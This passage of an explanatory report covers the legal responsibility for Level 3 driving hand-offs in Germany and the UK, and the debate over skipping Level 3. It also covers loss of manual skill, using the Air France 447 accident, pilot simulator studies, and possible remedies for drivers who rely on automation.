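City News Service reports that carmakers will bear some legal responsibility when Level 3 systems are driving. Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association told the news service that crash data could show within seconds whether a person or the system was in control. That would help in many cases, but not in one like the Xiaomi crash, where the driver had taken control only one to three seconds before impact. A court would also need to know what situation the driver faced when the car handed over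 control.

### Who is responsible during the hand-off

Germany's Road Traffic Act has covered Level 3 driving since 2017. A person who turns on the system is still legally the driver while it steers. The driver may look away from traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals them to. They must also take over if it is obvious from the circumstances that the system can no longer operate as intended. This second duty could be hard to apply, because a driver who is legally reading a newspaper may not notice what would be obvious to someone watching the road.

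Compensation follows separate rules. An injured person can generally claim from the vehicle's keeper without proving fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The driver can avoid personal liability by showing that they were not at fault. If a defect caused the crash, the insurer may try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Act requires cars to record when control passes between the driver and the system and when the system asks the driver to take over, which gives both sides some evidence.

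The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility more clearly. While an authorised system drives, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who is generally not criminally responsible for how the car drives. The company behind the system must answer to the regulator for its driving. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. After a transition demand, the protection lasts until the person takes control or the time allowed runs out. They then have a driver's responsibilities again, even if they have not taken control.

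Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the user-in-charge rules are not yet in force, and the government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, still refers to the earlier system of listing self-driving vehicles. That system comes from a 2018 law under which the insurer compensates victims first and can then claim against whoever was responsible.

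German and British law both protect the driver more clearly than a Level 2 owner is protected, but responsibility can pass to the driver instantly, before they are fully able to drive again. Suppose a driver takes the wheel three seconds after a request and hits a car in the next lane two seconds later. The driver was in control, but may not yet have known the other car was there. A German court could consider the short time when judging fault. The British rules would end the user's special protection when they took control, which might discourage people from taking over early. To judge such a case fairly, a court would need a record of the seconds before the takeover as well as the moment of impact.

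### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

The best argument for Level 3 is that it gives people notice and spares them from watching an uneventful road in case the system makes a rare mistake. The driver in Anhui had to understand a blocked road, choose a path and carry out the manoeuvre in a few seconds, which is the situation a Level 3 hand-off should prevent.

The objection to Drive Pilot is that it has brought little benefit. Its American owners could look away only in slow, heavy traffic on certain roads in good weather, and still had to stay awake and belted into the driver's seat. A low speed limit also creates more hand-offs, because the driver has to take over whenever traffic speeds up. Allowing 130 km/h would reduce the hand-offs, but the car would need to detect problems much farther ahead.

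A car that can do this and also reach the hard shoulder without help is already close to Level 4 on motorways. The hardest remaining difference to remove is how the car copes with a serious failure. Regulation 157 allows for a Level 3 system no longer meeting all its requirements after a severe fault, whereas a Level 4 car needs enough backup systems to stop safely even then. Carmakers that can afford those backups could let people sleep, a much larger benefit than letting them read in a traffic jam. The rules are also moving in that direction. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Countries could still object when the United Nations (2026) circulated the text in July.

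Skipping Level 3 therefore makes commercial sense, but its effect on safety depends on what carmakers sell in the meantime. S&P Global expects advanced Level 2 systems to spread much faster than Level 3 between 2026 and 2030. If Level 4 doesn't reach private Mercedes cars until after 2030, Mercedes owners will spend years supervising hands-free cars at motorway speed, and the system may not warn them when it makes a mistake.

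## Loss of manual skill: Air France 447 and what is known about drivers

Every hand-off to a driver relies on that person still being able to drive well. Bainbridge expected manual skill to fade without use. Airline pilots are a good group for testing this because they use autopilots for most of a flight and researchers can measure their flying in simulators. People most often cite the Air France 447 accident, though it is better evidence of skills the crew had never practised than of skills they had lost.

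### From autopilot disconnection to impact

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered its flight recorders from the seabed two years later. The BEA, France's air-accident investigation bureau, used them to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

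The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The co-pilot in the right seat takes over and raises the nose |
| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds briefly |
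| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speed readings |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, about 50 knots slower than before the climb |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot selects full thrust and raises the nose again |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

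A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In the A330's normal flight-control mode, computers limit the pilot's commands to prevent a stall. When the computers lost reliable airspeed readings, they switched to a mode called alternate law, which removed that protection. This mode also changed how the aircraft responded to sideways movements of the stick, and the pilot overcorrected as the aircraft rolled from side to side.

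His nose-up commands made the aircraft climb at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lose speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell, with the nose still pointing up. None of the three pilots identified the stall.

The speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most. The engines and control surfaces worked normally throughout.

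### Three causes that are easy to confuse

Surprise best explains the first few seconds. The flight had been calm, with the autopilot on, and the disconnection alarm was the crew's first sign of trouble. The BEA considered a startled reaction normal for any crew and thought it could explain the pilot's first, excessive pull on the stick. It found his continued pulling much harder to explain.

The crew also misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. They received no message that the computers had detected conflicting airspeeds. Instead, the screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and showed a maximum speed but no minimum. The pilot may have thought they were flying too fast, in which case raising the nose would have made sense. He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, as is the case in normal law.

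The stall warning became misleading because it made the correct action seem wrong. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the system treated its readings of the wing's angle as invalid and silenced the alarm. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the alarm returned. At least twice he responded by pulling back, which silenced the alarm but was the wrong action.

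Lack of practice made both difficulties worse. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly manually or deal with unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. They had practiced stalls in a simulator at around 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. At cruising height, the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller, so pilots have to use the controls more gently. The pilot applied full thrust and raised the nose to about 12 degrees, which resembled a procedure for low altitude.

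The pilots had largely never acquired this skill, because the autopilot normally flies the cruise. They may also have been out of practice at some ordinary flying. In the previous 30 days, the pilot at the controls had made one landing and the other co-pilot two. But the investigators did not measure how well either had flown in earlier years, so no one can tell from the accident whether their skill had declined.

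BEA also examined 17 similar failures on other flights. Crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which calls for a set nose angle and engine thrust, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. But earlier known failures had not led to large departures from the flight path. Confusion was common and usually survivable if the crew kept the aircraft steady. The Air France 447 crash resulted from confusion combined with the way the crew handled the aircraft.

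### What pilots forget

In an experiment published in 1971, researchers trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their ability to scan instruments and move the controls held up well, but they had become worse at remembering procedures, tracking their position and recognising abnormal situations.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in working airline pilots. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two said they ever practised with all the main flying aids off, but most controlled the aircraft well by hand.

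The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the navigation computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing approach, and three descended below the permitted height. Only one completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

The researchers also blocked the airspeed system, much as ice had on Air France 447. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots triggered the warning between four and 13 times. Most lowered the nose at the first warning, so they had not lost the basic response to a stall, and 15 eventually identified the fault.

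These pilots had no working alert for instrument failures and no help from the co-pilot in diagnosing them, so a normal crew might have done better. Casner and colleagues also had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so they could not tell whether the pilots had lost the ability to interpret strange readings or had never been good at it.

During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Because the study had only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The result fits the idea that pilots keep their skills by following what the automation does, but it may also be that less skilled pilots let their minds wander more.

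### Recent practice and precise flying

Skill at flying by hand can fade too, though it takes a precise enough test to detect this. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared two groups of pilots at a large European airline. The researchers chose nearly all the pilots at random, because volunteers might be unusually skilled. After the simulator's autopilot failed, each pilot had to fly a landing approach by hand.

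| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Average total flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Strayed outside licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

With groups this small, the difference in the last row could be due to chance. The difference in precision was clearer, with the captains' typical error about two and a half times as large sideways and more than twice as large vertically. But the captains were 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the groups differed in more than recent practice.

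Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) separated some of these factors by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, with long-haul pilots flying less precisely. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. Rank alone can't explain the result, because both fleets included captains and first officers, but the groups still differed in more than practice, since long-haul and short-haul crews often fly different aircraft.

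These findings are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in practice. A pilot may fly less accurately than before and still be able to land safely by hand. Pilots may not notice the decline. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Gillen in which pilots rated their manual flying higher than their simulator results justified.

### What airlines had to change

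After Air France 447, the BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, require pilots to regularly practise hand-flying an aircraft close to a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also wanted them to train in the different flight-control modes and face surprises in the simulator. The BEA asked for more training in teamwork under stress because the two co-pilots had not clearly told each other what they were trying to do.

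The US regulator, the FAA, prepared guidance recommending similar stall exercises and practice with startling events. The guidance was not binding, but European and US training rules followed later. Air France had already added a simulator session in summer 2009, covering unreliable airspeed, manual flight at altitude and the approach to a stall.

Some of the changes after the crash removed the need for skill. Air France finished replacing the type of Pitot probe fitted to the aircraft within two weeks, and BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for conflicting airspeeds. Preventing a failure or identifying it clearly, where engineers can do so, is more dependable than training every pilot to diagnose it.

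### Three different problems for drivers

A driver may handle a takeover badly because they lost a skill, never had it, or weren't paying attention, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

| Problem | How to recognise it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Skill has faded | An attentive driver does worse than they used to | Regular practice |
| Skill never developed | An attentive new driver has little experience of the situation | More manual driving while learning |
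| Attention has lapsed | The driver copes well when warned in time | Monitoring, earlier warnings or less reliance on the driver |

Most of the evidence from automated-car crashes concerns attention. Uber's safety driver in Tempe, for example, had responded promptly to an alarm earlier in the drive, so her crash doesn't show that she had forgotten how to take over.

Takeover experiments don't measure loss of skill either. Drivers steer unsteadily just after taking control, probably because they are still getting back into the task. A skill built up over years is unlikely to disappear during a simulator session. The month-long trials of Volvo and Tesla cars lasted longer, but their findings on glances, phones and warnings can't show whether anyone became worse at driving by hand.

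Some evidence suggests that experience alone doesn't keep driving skill high. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in real cars by Duncan, Williams and Brown, who concluded that even an average experienced motorist may lack adequate skills despite having once mastered them. The experiment predates today's automation, so it shows that skill can slip, or bad habits can develop, while people still do all the driving themselves.

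The pilot studies suggest which driving skills might be at risk. Steering and braking resemble the well-practised hand control that pilots largely kept. Judging which car is about to change lanes, or working out why the automation has stopped steering, is closer to the tasks they found difficult. It is reasonable to expect the same pattern in drivers, but these studies did not test them.

To test whether automation erodes driving skill, researchers could measure people's manual driving, give half of them automation for a year, and then test everyone again with their full attention on the road. The tests would need to include difficult traffic, because driving on a quiet road might show only whether people can still stay in their lane.

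New drivers who learn in a car that handles most motorway traffic may pass the driving test without much experience of merging or keeping a safe gap at speed. Like the Air France co-pilots with manual flying at high altitude, they would not have developed much skill in the first place. A before-and-after study of experienced drivers would miss this, so researchers would have to compare people who learned with and without automation.

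### Why pilots are an imperfect guide

Airlines select their pilots, train them for each type of aircraft and keep testing them. The pilots in the 2014 Haslbeck study had four simulator sessions a year. Most drivers pass one road test and may never take another. If pilots become less precise despite this training and testing, drivers might do worse, particularly those who never learned the skill thoroughly.

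Unlike someone driving alone, pilots also have a colleague beside them who can notice their mistakes. On Air France 447 this helped only briefly, when the second co-pilot noticed the climb.

A crew at cruising altitude often has minutes to solve a problem. Air France 447 hit the sea 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, although the crew lost control within the first minute. Drivers in the takeover experiments often had five to seven seconds. Drivers can't read a checklist in that time, so they depend on quick, familiar responses more than pilots do.

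Other differences favour the driver. Most people can practise on any journey, while a long-haul pilot may land only a few times a month. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year and lets the car handle 80% of them still drives almost 40 miles a week manually. That is a fifth of the practice they would get without automation, roughly the same ratio as between the two Haslbeck groups' landings. But those miles could be poor preparation if they are all on quiet local roads and the takeovers happen in motorway traffic.

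### Practice, training or keeping people at the wheel

Scheduled manual driving is the simplest remedy. The link between recent practice and precise flying supports it, but the airline studies compared groups of pilots and did not test a practice schedule. Practice also has to include the tasks that automation takes over. Casner and colleagues doubted that pilots kept their instrument skills sharp by moving the controls as directed by a computer. By the same reasoning, holding the wheel while the car steers is probably poor practice for driving without help.

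Manual practice may also cause crashes. Suppose a million owners each drive an extra 500 miles a year by hand, and manual driving causes one more crash per million miles than automated driving. The practice would cause 500 extra crashes a year, so it would have to prevent more than 500 others to be worthwhile. If the automation were no safer than the driver, the main drawback of practice would be inconvenience.

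Recurrent training could cover emergencies too dangerous to rehearse on the road, but the evidence from aviation is mixed. All three Air France pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season, but it lacked the many warning messages they faced over the Atlantic. In the 747 study, pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others. Training probably has to vary the faults and keep them unexpected, which makes it harder to design and assess.

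It would also take a lot of the public's time and money. A two-hour session every year would take two million hours for each million drivers, plus the expense of instructors and simulators. Short computer exercises in recognising hazards would take much less time and money. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators may help pilots maintain this kind of mental skill, but this would need to be tested with drivers.

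A car could instead leave the person steering and intervene only to prevent a crash. Automatic emergency braking already works this way, and good evidence supports it. Leaving the person steering preserves practice and may also help the driver pay attention. The 747 pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when they worked the controls under computer guidance and 7% when they flew without that guidance.

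The owner then has to drive the whole way, which removes the main attraction of a Level 3 car and doesn't help people who cannot drive. A Level 4 car avoids the problem differently, because its passengers need no driving skill while the car stays within its operational design domain. They still need that skill if they take over driving where the domain ends.
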